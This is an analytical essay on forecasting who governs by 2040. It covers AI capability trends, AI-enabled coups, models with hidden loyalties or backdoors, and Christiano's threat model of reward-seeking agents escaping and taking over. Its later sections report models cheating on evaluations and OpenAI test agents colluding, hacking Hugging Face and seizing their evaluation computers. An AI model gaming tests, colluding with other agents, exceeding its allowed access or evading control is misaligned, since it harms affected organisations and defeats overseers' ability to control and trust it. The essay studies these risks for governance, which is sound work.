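The case for using scenarios in AI governance is fairly modest. Scenarios make an outcome harder to overlook and expose the assumptions behind a plan, but there is much less reason to think that someone who has read five of them can tell which is most likely.

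### The charge of inevitability

Critics object that vivid stories about AI make one path look inevitable. Readers remember the race and the takeover and forget that the stories included a choice. If these stories convince officials that a race is coming, they may start one.

Some scenarios invite this complaint because they treat major developments as fixed. *AI 2027* has two endings, but they branch late. By the time the committee meets, one company leads the world, its AI does its research, and China is close behind. The scenario offers no alternative to any of these developments. The British scenarios create a similar impression because they leave out the UK government's responses, so trends that ministers could try to change seem beyond their control.

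Defenders can reply that without such stories, people go on assuming that 2040 will look much like today, which is also a scenario, and one that nobody has examined. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in a book on Pearl Harbor of "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A concrete story is also easier to challenge than a vague fear. Anyone who thinks that OpenBrain could not automate its research by 2027, or that China could not steal the model, can point to the passage and explain why.

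This is a good defence of writing vivid scenarios, but not of writing only one kind. Takeovers and extinctions make better stories than a decade of procurement reform, so they get more readers and start to seem more likely. Scenario writers can correct for this by putting branch points early, while legislatures and voters can still affect the outcome, and by giving dull outcomes the same care as dramatic ones. *AI 2040*, the follow-up to *AI 2027*, makes a start with a scenario in which governments choose to wait. An autocracy that buys a great deal of AI, uses it badly and falls in 2038 deserves a scenario of the same length.

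## Measuring the drivers

A forecaster has to find out where each driver stands, which way it is moving, and how far to trust the measurement, whereas a scenario can assume that AI advances quickly or that the courts resist pressure. Six drivers matter most to who governs in 2040: how fast AI capability advances, how concentrated control of frontier AI is, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, how much of the state's work machines can do, how healthy political institutions are, and how much the United States and China cooperate. The list overlaps with the uncertainties identified by the Government Office for Science.

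Several organisations test new AI models within weeks of release, but hardly anyone counts how many of a government's decisions AI could take over.

### The pace of capability

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with 50 per cent success. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore fails half of the tasks that take people two hours.

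In mid-2025 the horizon was doubling about every seven months, as Infobae reported in *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025). In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. The old tasks gave 165 days for the same period, so some of the apparent speed-up came from the change in tasks.

By May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR regarded measurements above that as unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Cheating also made horizons harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated runs in which the model exploited bugs or extracted hidden answers.

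In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new set has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially at some kinds of work but were weaker at work that called for judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

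Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to reduce the effect of any single test's ceiling. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI compared a straight-line trend since 2023 with several curves and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including its index and METR's time horizons. The cause seemed to be new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering.

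Neither measure has a natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* illustrates the problem with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether one point on an AI index is the same amount of improvement everywhere. A claim that progress has doubled therefore depends partly on how the index is scaled.

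METR made such a claim that autumn, after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing employees. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to build models) was not the cause. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses METR's uncertainty about that number.

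This is the most important recent evidence about pace, but outsiders cannot check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

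Evidence from everyday work is less dramatic. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan*, 2026). Some of the rise may have come from researchers delegating different tasks. The agents did far better at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at writing code for the systems that run finished models (25 per cent). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening.

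Naam makes a strong case about the current level of AI capability but a weaker one about where it is heading. A success rate that doubles in seven months is rapid progress by most standards, even from a low base. A forecaster could reasonably assume fast progress on work that a computer can check, slower progress on work that needs judgement, and a wide range of dates for when gains in the first kind of work lead to gains in the second.

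Faster AI progress mostly favours rule by a few or by AI, because institutions have less time to respond. The European Union, for example, took over three years to pass its AI Act. Slower progress gives voters and legislatures more time to act, but it also gives autocrats more time to learn to use AI tools.

Legislatures may also learn about fast progress late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR said in the assessment that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

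### Concentration at the frontier

The simplest measure of concentration is how many developers are near the frontier. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long, realistic tasks in 11 fields. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* lists the top five models, which came from four American companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta. The models completed between 8.5 and 12 per cent of the tasks, which suggests that several developers are near the frontier and none is far ahead.

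The count covers only models that outsiders can test. By early November Anthropic had three more that it had not released, the first of which finished training in July. METR's figures are also weak evidence that Anthropic might be pulling ahead of other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The gap is worth tracking, but it is too ambiguous to change a forecast much.

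Computing power is more concentrated by country than by company. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that about 75 per cent of the computing performance in their dataset was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. Private companies' share rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity and would miss secret military clusters.

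The supply of chips is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. A state that controlled either company could decide who else gets to build frontier AI.

Capital spending shows who can afford to keep developing the most advanced AI. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and that the largest runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Announcements like this are a poor measure, since companies can cancel or delay projects, or count the same money twice. Actual spending is a better measure, but the figures include ordinary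 cloud computing as well as AI.

CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* cites estimates that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, while algorithms become about three times more efficient. At those rates, a developer with a fixed budget falls further behind the leader every year. But older capabilities become cheaper to reproduce, because matching what the leader could do three years ago takes only about a twenty-seventh of the computing it took then.

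High concentration favours permanent rule by a few, because fewer people have to agree or be coerced. It also makes democratic control easier to enforce, because a regulator can put inspectors in four companies but not in four thousand. Whether concentration helps or hurts the public depends on who can give orders to those companies.

### What a six-month lead is worth

The number of developers matters less than the gap in capability between them, which depends on the pace of progress. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every d months, a developer six months ahead of another has AI that can complete tasks 2^(6/d) times as long.

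| | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage | 2^(6/7), about 1.8 times | 2^6, or 64 times |
| Follower's AI can complete | 10-hour tasks | 10-hour tasks |
| Leader's AI can complete | 18-hour tasks | 640-hour tasks, or 16 working weeks |

METR estimated in 2025 that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a developer six months behind the leader has an AI nearly as good, which courts, rivals and journalists can use to check what the leader is doing. Doubling every month is hypothetical and would require AI to do most of the research that improves AI. A six-month lag would then separate an AI that can finish a day's work from one that can finish about three months' work.

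The present looks much closer to the slow column. If the doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic also applied to the growth in task lengths, their doubling time would fall from seven months to three and a half, and a developer with a six-month lead would have AI that could handle tasks about 3.3 times as long as its rival's could. That would be a commercial advantage, but probably not enough to overpower a state.

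The calculation assumes that both developers speed up together. If only the leader automates its research, its lead becomes longer as well as more valuable. A theft could also erase the lead. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worries that a laboratory that paused while holding a dangerous model might have it stolen, leaving it level with a less careful rival. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorses that worry in his summary of an interview with Christiano, and doubts that anyone could protect a widely deployed model from a determined state. A forecast of a six-month lead should therefore account for the leader's security.

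### The lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI has measured this lag as the number of months open-weight models take to match the scores of closed ones. In 2024 it estimated the lag at about a year, and in October 2025 at about three months on average. The two studies used different methods, so their estimates don't establish that the lag shrank by three-quarters.

GDPx, a newer comparison, is less favourable to open-weight models. The Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 completed 5.4 and 2.7 per cent of its tasks, compared with 12 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Open-weight models may do better on familiar benchmarks than on new, messy work. However, DeepSeek's entry was from its lighter Flash line, and the gap in completion rates can't be converted into a lag in months.

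Measured lags also compare open-weight models only with publicly released ones. If open-weight models trail released models by three months, and the best internal models are another four months ahead, the gap that matters for a seizure of power is about seven months. Anyone who downloads a model still needs computers to run it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, guesses that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do.

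A short lag spreads power, because an opposition party, a city government or a small country can run a capable model that no foreign company can switch off, and rulers face opponents who are nearly as well equipped. It also gives criminals the same capability.

In early December 2026, American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and the government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to new encryption. Thezvi notes in *AI #197* that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. If they had no such lead and a gang used a downloaded model to empty bank accounts across a continent, voters would probably demand licences for large computers, monitoring of data centres and emergency powers for whoever promised to stop such thefts. Open models would then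 have helped to produce the central control that their supporters hoped to prevent.

A short lag between closed and open models favours democratic control where defences against misuse are good, but may favour authoritarian control where they are poor. Forecasters should therefore record the damage that attackers do with open models as well as the lag.

### Machines that do the state's work

This driver needs two measurements, of what machines could do for a state and of what they already do. Both are poor.

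Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute estimated in 2024 that British central government handles about a billion transactions with citizens a year. About 143 million of these are complex but repetitive, and the researchers judged 84 per cent of those highly automatable. They based that figure on what the tasks involve and did not test whether a machine could do them. SemiAnalysis did test models on tasks for GDPx, but deliberately left out government to concentrate on industries where it expected AI to earn the most. Of the fields it tested, law and finance were the closest to government office work. Every model scored zero in law, and all but one scored zero in finance.

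Those scores come from hard tasks with an eight-hour limit and no help. A ministry could automate the easy nine-tenths of its caseload long before any model passed those tasks. Officials exercise discretion in the remaining tenth, which includes most of the orders they might refuse. A count of automated transactions will therefore overstate how far a ruler could do without people.

It is even harder to measure how far machines can replace soldiers and police. Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but those robots can't fight or patrol streets. War offers better evidence. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported an assault near Kharkiv using only ground robots and aerial drones, with no infantry. The machines replaced the soldiers most likely to be shot, but the assault still depended on people who could refuse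 to operate, repair or supply them.

A better measure would be the smallest number of people who must cooperate to keep a capital city under control for a month. Nobody publishes that number, but a forecaster could approximate it by counting operators per drone, technicians per data centre and officers who must approve an arrest, then tracking whether the counts fall.

A ruler who replaced his clerks with AI would also need it to obey him. CFG warns that developers could engineer an AI workforce to be loyal to one person, which no recruiter can do with human staff. Current systems are nowhere near that reliable. In GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one rule of the task in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

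As machines replace more of the state's workers, rulers depend less on the public, which weakens every form of rule that can still be revised. Progress on making the machines obedient then determines which extreme becomes more likely. Obedient machines make permanent rule by a few people more likely, while capable but disobedient machines make rule by AI more likely.

### The health of democracies and autocracies

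V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks more than 4,000 experts to rate countries on hundreds of questions and combines their answers statistically. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties, and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive. V-Dem counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in over two decades that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. About 72 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies. Forty-five countries were becoming more autocratic and 19 more democratic.

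Freedom House, an American non-profit, scores countries from 0 to 100 on 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. It found that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year running, with scores falling in 60 countries and rising in 34.

The two indices agree partly because both rest on expert judgement. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng instead used measures that need less interpretation, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic or stricter. Defenders of the indices answer that modern autocrats keep elections but weaken the courts, which counting defeated incumbents would miss. That seems right for some countries, such as Hungary under Viktor Orbán, who stayed in power until he lost the April 2026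 election. The dispute is still a good reason not to read much into a change of one or two hundredths.

A larger gap for this forecast is that none of the indices' headline scores measures who sets the aims of the software used in ministries. The indices track elections, courts and the press, so Country A, the hypothetical state where twelve people direct the AI systems regardless of what voters decide, could keep a respectable score for years.

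Even so, in a country with independent courts and a history of peaceful transfers of power, more safeguards would have to fail before anyone could rule unchecked, and more people would notice. Falling democracy scores suggest that authoritarian rule is becoming more likely, though at first it could still collapse. They are weaker evidence of whether it would become permanent, which depends more on the AI systems.

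### Cooperation between the United States and China

There is no index of cooperation on AI. A forecaster can list the two governments' agreements and note whether each one limits anything, whether the other side can verify compliance, and whether anyone has given something up to comply.

By that standard there is very little. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement has no inspections, and neither government gave up a weapon to make it. In September 2026 the two countries also agreed to hold talks on AI, which have so far produced no limit that anyone could verify.

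CFG explains that verification is difficult because satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether it is training a harmless chatbot or a system with military uses. CFG suspects that serious cooperation may come only after an incident bad enough to force it. If so, a crisis could raise this driver just as the others were getting worse.

Cooperation usually favours democratic control, because governments that fear each other less can afford to slow down and give legislatures time to catch up. But a deal between two governments could also exclude everyone else. If the US and China agreed to license all advanced AI and to keep each other in power, foreign rivalry would no longer check either government. It therefore matters whether an agreement includes inspectors who answer to the public.

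### Expert dates and the 2040 horizon

Estimates of when human-level AI will arrive range from the present to the next century. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that people may look back on GPT-6 Astra as the first artificial general intelligence. Outsiders disagreed, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, because the model scored 99.9 per cent on a well-known puzzle benchmark when run with OpenAI's preferred software but 62.7 per cent with the neutral version.

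Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that AI would be close to fully automating the company's research by the end of 2027, a result thezvi reports with approval.

Researchers as a group expect it later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and found even odds of it by 2047. A nearly equivalent question in the same survey produced a much later date.

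| Who | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | Artificial general intelligence | About now |
| Todd | AI research at Anthropic close to fully automated | Plausibly end of 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | One in three by late 2027 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 10 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines could fully take over every occupation | 50 per cent by 2116 |

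The survey's two medians are 69 years apart, which shows how much the wording of the question matters. The median for the first milestone also moved quickly, from 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier to 2047. The survey is now three years old, so it predates METR's findings and all other evidence from 2026. Christiano and Todd use the recent evidence, but they rely on a trend that METR itself describes as very uncertain. A sensible forecast would put the middle of the range earlier than 2047 and keep a large share of the probability after 2040.

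The later human-level AI arrives, the fewer routes to permanent rule can be completed by 2040. Suppose a government needs six years after that arrival to build enough robots to replace its army. If the AI arrives in 2030, the government can finish by 2036. If it arrives in 2038, the government will still depend on soldiers who can mutiny in 2040, so it can't complete this route within the forecast period. Routes that need only software, such as an AI system taking over networks, take much less time.

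The later human-level AI arrives, the lower the risk of algorithmic or authoritarian rule by 2040, but the risk falls less for routes that don't require such AI. Officials can delegate decisions to mediocre systems, and autocrats can run cameras and informers with the tools of 2026. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2050 should therefore give permanent algorithmic rule by 2040 a low probability, but be much more concerned about authoritarian rule that could still fall.

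## Sudden routes: a seizure of power by a few people or by AI systems

People have seized power within days, but always with the help of others. A coup needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out the new government's orders and engineers to keep the electricity on, and any of them may refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late one evening and sent troops to the National Assembly. The soldiers hesitated and never cleared the chamber, 190 members voted to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn.

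Every extra accomplice also makes a plot harder to keep secret. If each plotter has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the plot, the chance that nobody does is about 12 per cent with 20 plotters and 73 per cent with three. The 10 per cent is only an illustration, because real plotters pick people they trust and frighten the rest, but a coup that needed three people would be much harder to catch than one that needed 20.

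Rulers also need people to pay taxes. Dean Ball, who works on these questions at OpenAI, argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that the output of data centres could replace wages as a source of revenue, just as machines could replace soldiers and police. He says a government might then not need to bargain with most of its people.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told Gultasli in *Tom Davidson* that officials, like soldiers, can resist an illegal order. Officials who doubt that an order is legal can question it or carry it out slowly. AI systems trained for complete obedience would do neither.

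### How AI could replace accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three risk factors: AI loyal to an institution's leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful systems. They are concerned with AI that outperforms the best human experts in the fields that matter most for seizing power, such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

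A leader could staff an institution with AI that obeys only that leader. This would be most dangerous in an army, where a few people could command autonomous weapons without persuading any soldiers. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be careful about full autonomy, but also expect competition between countries to push them into adopting it too quickly. Even without armed machines, a head of state could use obedient AI in the civil service to watch opponents, censor critics and produce propaganda until the leader was strong enough for an executive coup.

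This kind of loyalty may be visible. If the interior ministry's AI puts the president's orders above the law, a contract or set of instructions probably provides for this, and a legislature or court could demand to see those documents.

Hidden loyalty would be much harder to find. An AI system could appear to serve the law and the public while secretly working for one person. Copying increases the danger because a whole workforce could come from a few compromised systems. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the leaders of AI projects. A chief executive who had already replaced the staff with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal without any other person knowing.

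Part of this has some experimental support. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* cites work in which Anthropic trained models to behave normally until they met a secret trigger, and found that standard safety training could fail to remove the hidden behaviour. Anthropic was not testing political loyalty, and a model that misbehaves on cue is far simpler than one that secretly pursues somebody's interests for years in situations its makers never foresaw. Inspecting models for hidden loyalty is therefore reasonable, but nobody has shown that such loyalty would work on the scale a coup requires.

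Exclusive access to advanced AI could help a small group seize power even if the AI in the army and the ministries obeyed the law. If a few executives or officials had AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking, they could gain influence gradually and stage a coup only when they were likely to win. Davidson told Gultasli that companies might keep their best systems to themselves because they may gain more by using them for research than by selling them, or because a model good enough at hacking may be too dangerous to release. Either way, perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand people would control the technology while everyone else knew little about it.

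Replacing people with copies of one AI also makes it less likely that some will refuse an order while others obey. A thousand soldiers offer roughly a thousand chances for someone to refuse to fire on parliament, but a thousand copies of one model offer closer to one, because they all had the same training. If the model reliably refuses, though, a plotter cannot win over a few sympathetic units, as coup leaders usually do. Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would at least give each provider's model a separate chance to refuse.

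### Routes to rule by a few people

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post in Forethought's newsletter, tries to estimate how likely the different routes are. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. A figure for 2040 would also have to allow for the chance that either assumption fails, and for timing.

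More than half of the 23 per cent comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government add up to about 8 per cent.

**An autocracy overtakes the democracies.** An autocrat starts closer to global control than anyone else because he already controls his own country. China's highest political body, the Politburo Standing Committee, has seven members, so if it ran the world, that would count as control by fewer than 25 people, even without a coup in Beijing.

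The autocracy would first have to catch up, through its own research or by stealing a model, which Christiano thinks China could do (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). It would then need enough chips to run and improve its AI, and would have to turn its lead into military or economic power over other countries before they caught up.

The main obstacle for an autocracy is the strength of the democracies. About three-quarters of the computing performance that Pilz and colleagues counted was in the United States, and several democracies have nuclear weapons or allies that do. Davidson has the opposite worry, and told Gultasli that the United States might end up with almost sole control of the most powerful systems. An autocracy's chances look better over a century than over the 14 years to 2040, so this route should probably make up a smaller share of any forecast for 2040 than of the 23 per cent.

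**An elected leader joins forces with an AI company.** The leader would supply the army and legal authority that the company lacked, and the company would supply the AI.

A seizure of power might begin with a real emergency, such as a large cyberattack. The government gives one company a contract, computing power and protection from lawsuits, and in return gets AI systems that nobody else has. The leader puts them into the ministries and security services, under the control of the leader's office. Opponents come under investigation. A court rules the arrangement illegal, and the outcome then depends on whether the people and AI systems running the state obey the court or the leader.

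Parliament could stop this early by insisting on several suppliers. Later, officials and officers who can still refuse would be the most likely obstacle, especially if rival companies' AI helps opposition parties and journalists work out what is happening. Once the leader no longer needs those officials, the court has very few ways to enforce its ruling.

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord on self-regulation. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, criticises it for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and giving no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. The accord doesn't fit this route well, because it covers several rival companies and grants none of them exclusive rights. But it doesn't help outsiders see a company's dealings with the president.

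**A company leader acts alone.** 80,000 Hours has discussed a scenario in which one company's AI gets far ahead of its competitors' and its executives come to dominate the United States and eventually the world. The company would automate its research, keep its best systems to itself, and either gain enough wealth and influence to overpower other institutions or sell the government AI systems with hidden loyalties. The crucial moments would be the loss of the last employees who understood the research, any outside inspection of the models, and the army's decision about whose AI to buy.

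nonplus gives company leaders only about 8 per cent mainly because they would have to get past their own government, which could see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The government certainly has the means: it can send police to a data centre, and the company can't send police to the White House. Whether it would see the danger in time is less clear. New data centres are hard to hide, but Davidson points out that better algorithms can make AI far more capable on the same chips, and outsiders might not notice. METR's staff had to spend weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how fast its models were improving. If officials depend on what companies choose to tell them, 8 per cent may be too low.

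**Military commanders use AI weapons.** 80,000 Hours lists military coups as a separate route, in which a commander, or even a foreign government, gains control of autonomous weapons. For this to happen, an army would have to automate much of its fighting force and give a few people unsupervised command of it. The most direct obstacles would be rules that require several independent authorities to approve extreme actions, and other armed services with their own weapons and a separate chain of command.

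These probabilities are useful mostly because they make the reasoning behind them easier to challenge. nonplus describes them as gut estimates mixed with a simple model, and the model's inputs are gut estimates too. Such a model can keep the estimates consistent with one another, but it cannot make the inputs more reliable. The sources also overlap. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar published their paper at Forethought, nonplus wrote for Forethought's newsletter, and 80,000 Hours based its account of power grabs largely on that paper. Agreement among them is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among people who had worked separately.

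Because the cut-off is 25 people, a ruling party with a central committee of 200 could permanently shut everyone else out of power and still not count.

### Could one project gain a decisive lead?

The autocracy and company routes depend heavily on one project getting so far ahead that nobody can resist it. An elected leader could seize power with a smaller lead, because the state's forces already follow the leader's orders.

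The argument that one developer could gain a decisive lead starts from AI that does AI research. If the best AI also makes the fastest improvements, the leader's advantage could keep growing. In a simple model, this depends on whether AI improves faster than research gets harder. Let A be the capability of a developer's AI, and let it grow at a rate of A^(1+r) a year. If r is zero, A grows exponentially. If r is above zero, improvements in AI more than offset the growing difficulty of research, and A's percentage growth rate rises. If r is below zero, research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, and the percentage growth rate falls. The leader starts at A = 1, and a follower takes the same path six months later.

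| Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 23 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1.8 | 4 | 49 |
| r = 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| r = −0.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The three cases look almost the same after six months, but one produces an overwhelming lead before the end of the second year. Observers who wait for clear evidence that r is positive might have very little time to act on it.

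The growth in the top row can't continue indefinitely, because at r = 0.5 the formula makes capability infinite after two years. A shortage of chips, electricity or time for experiments would have to slow it at some point. Davidson, who has studied these bottlenecks, told Gultasli that the odds of the software loop continuing without hitting them might be about 50–50. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled doesn't show which row is correct, because a single speed-up is compatible with all three.

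The model also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, researchers change jobs, companies publish results and spies steal models. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists, as one possible result of building AGI, a world where not much happens because bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and governments cope. That outcome deserves a substantial probability.

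Rivals might also act before the leader wins, since a state that sees it is about to lose for good has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader's AI programme. A visible lead is therefore dangerous to hold and could result in a great-power war that leaves nobody in control of the future. A hidden lead is safer for the leader but worse for everyone else. Better monitoring would make a quiet seizure of power less likely, but it could make a pre-emptive attack more likely unless the rivals had already agreed on what to do.

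Even a very large lead in capability does not guarantee control. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. A company that reached 1 per cent and then doubled its share every year would need more than five years to pass half of the world's GDP. Building a robot army takes factories, metals and time, and other people can see it happening.

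A plotter can avoid some of these delays by taking over forces that already exist. This is why the elected leader's alliance with a company seems the most plausible of the sudden human routes before 2040. It needs no global lead, and the people involved could believe they were following lawful orders for much of the process.

Timing is still difficult for a plotter. Acting before machines have replaced the soldiers and officials means facing the problem that defeated Yoon, while waiting gives legislators, rivals and journalists years to notice that one company's software has replaced the police. The danger is greatest where the replacement happens for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with an enemy, and somebody later discovers that it makes a seizure of power possible.

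Courts would have trouble with a fast-moving crisis. Davidson asks people to imagine events unfolding ten times faster while governments work at their usual speed. An emergency hearing that took three weeks would then be like one taking seven months today. Judges would do better with the power to suspend a system immediately and hear the arguments afterwards, provided someone could still carry out the suspension.

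### Christiano's case that AI systems could take over

If alignment fails, people who use AI to seize power may not keep it, and AI systems could end up in charge without anyone attempting a coup. The 23 per cent figure from nonplus excludes this possibility by assumption.

Christiano argued in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that the possibility of an AI takeover should be taken seriously. He and Wiblin published the lectures with an introduction. Christiano used to run AI safety work for the American government and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals control the Earth as humans do now, and a person who wanted to stop them would have as little chance as one person trying to stop the American military.

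He begins by asking what would happen if AI research had a burst of results like the one in mathematics in October 2026, when AI produced work that he thinks surpassed the previous decade's. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI research is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but also gets far more money and attention. He suggested that within four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything.

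Developers train models by rewarding high scores, and models have increasingly learned to get those scores by cheating and lying. Penalties for this sometimes make them cheat more cleverly. Christiano told Patel that better grading could help with the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

If a capable enough AI system pursues high scores, its surest way to get them might be to control whatever does the scoring. It would then have to stop people from taking back control. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, outlines how Christiano thinks this could escalate. In this scenario, a company's internal agents gain control of the company, copy themselves outside it, take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally overthrow the American government.

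Christiano gives several numbers for this, and they answer different questions.

| Condition | Period | Chance of an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | Not stated | Something like a coin flip |
| Developers take no precautions that slow them significantly | One year | Significantly more than 10 per cent |
| All things considered | One year | Closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent |
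| Realistic policy responses | Three years | "Exceptionally high", but no figure |

The numbers are at least consistent with his one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and an unrestrained race makes takeover 50% likely once superintelligence exists, the chance of takeover within the year is about one in six, which fits the second row. But Christiano stresses that these estimates aren't based on a quantitative model or a set of comparable past cases. The 50% figure is an informed opinion about the worst way to proceed, so a forecaster should not treat it as the probability of rule by AI.

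Readers also can't simply add this figure to nonplus's 23 per cent, because one applies only if alignment has been solved and the other covers the risk that it won't be.

### The incidents of 2026

Much of the new evidence for Christiano's view comes from agents that broke out of tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their own message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. According to Görgen, OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had also reached websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission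 that summer.

According to Wiblin's summary of the lectures, the agents at OpenAI ended up taking over the computers that ran their evaluation, and the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would. In Christiano's reading, the two main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

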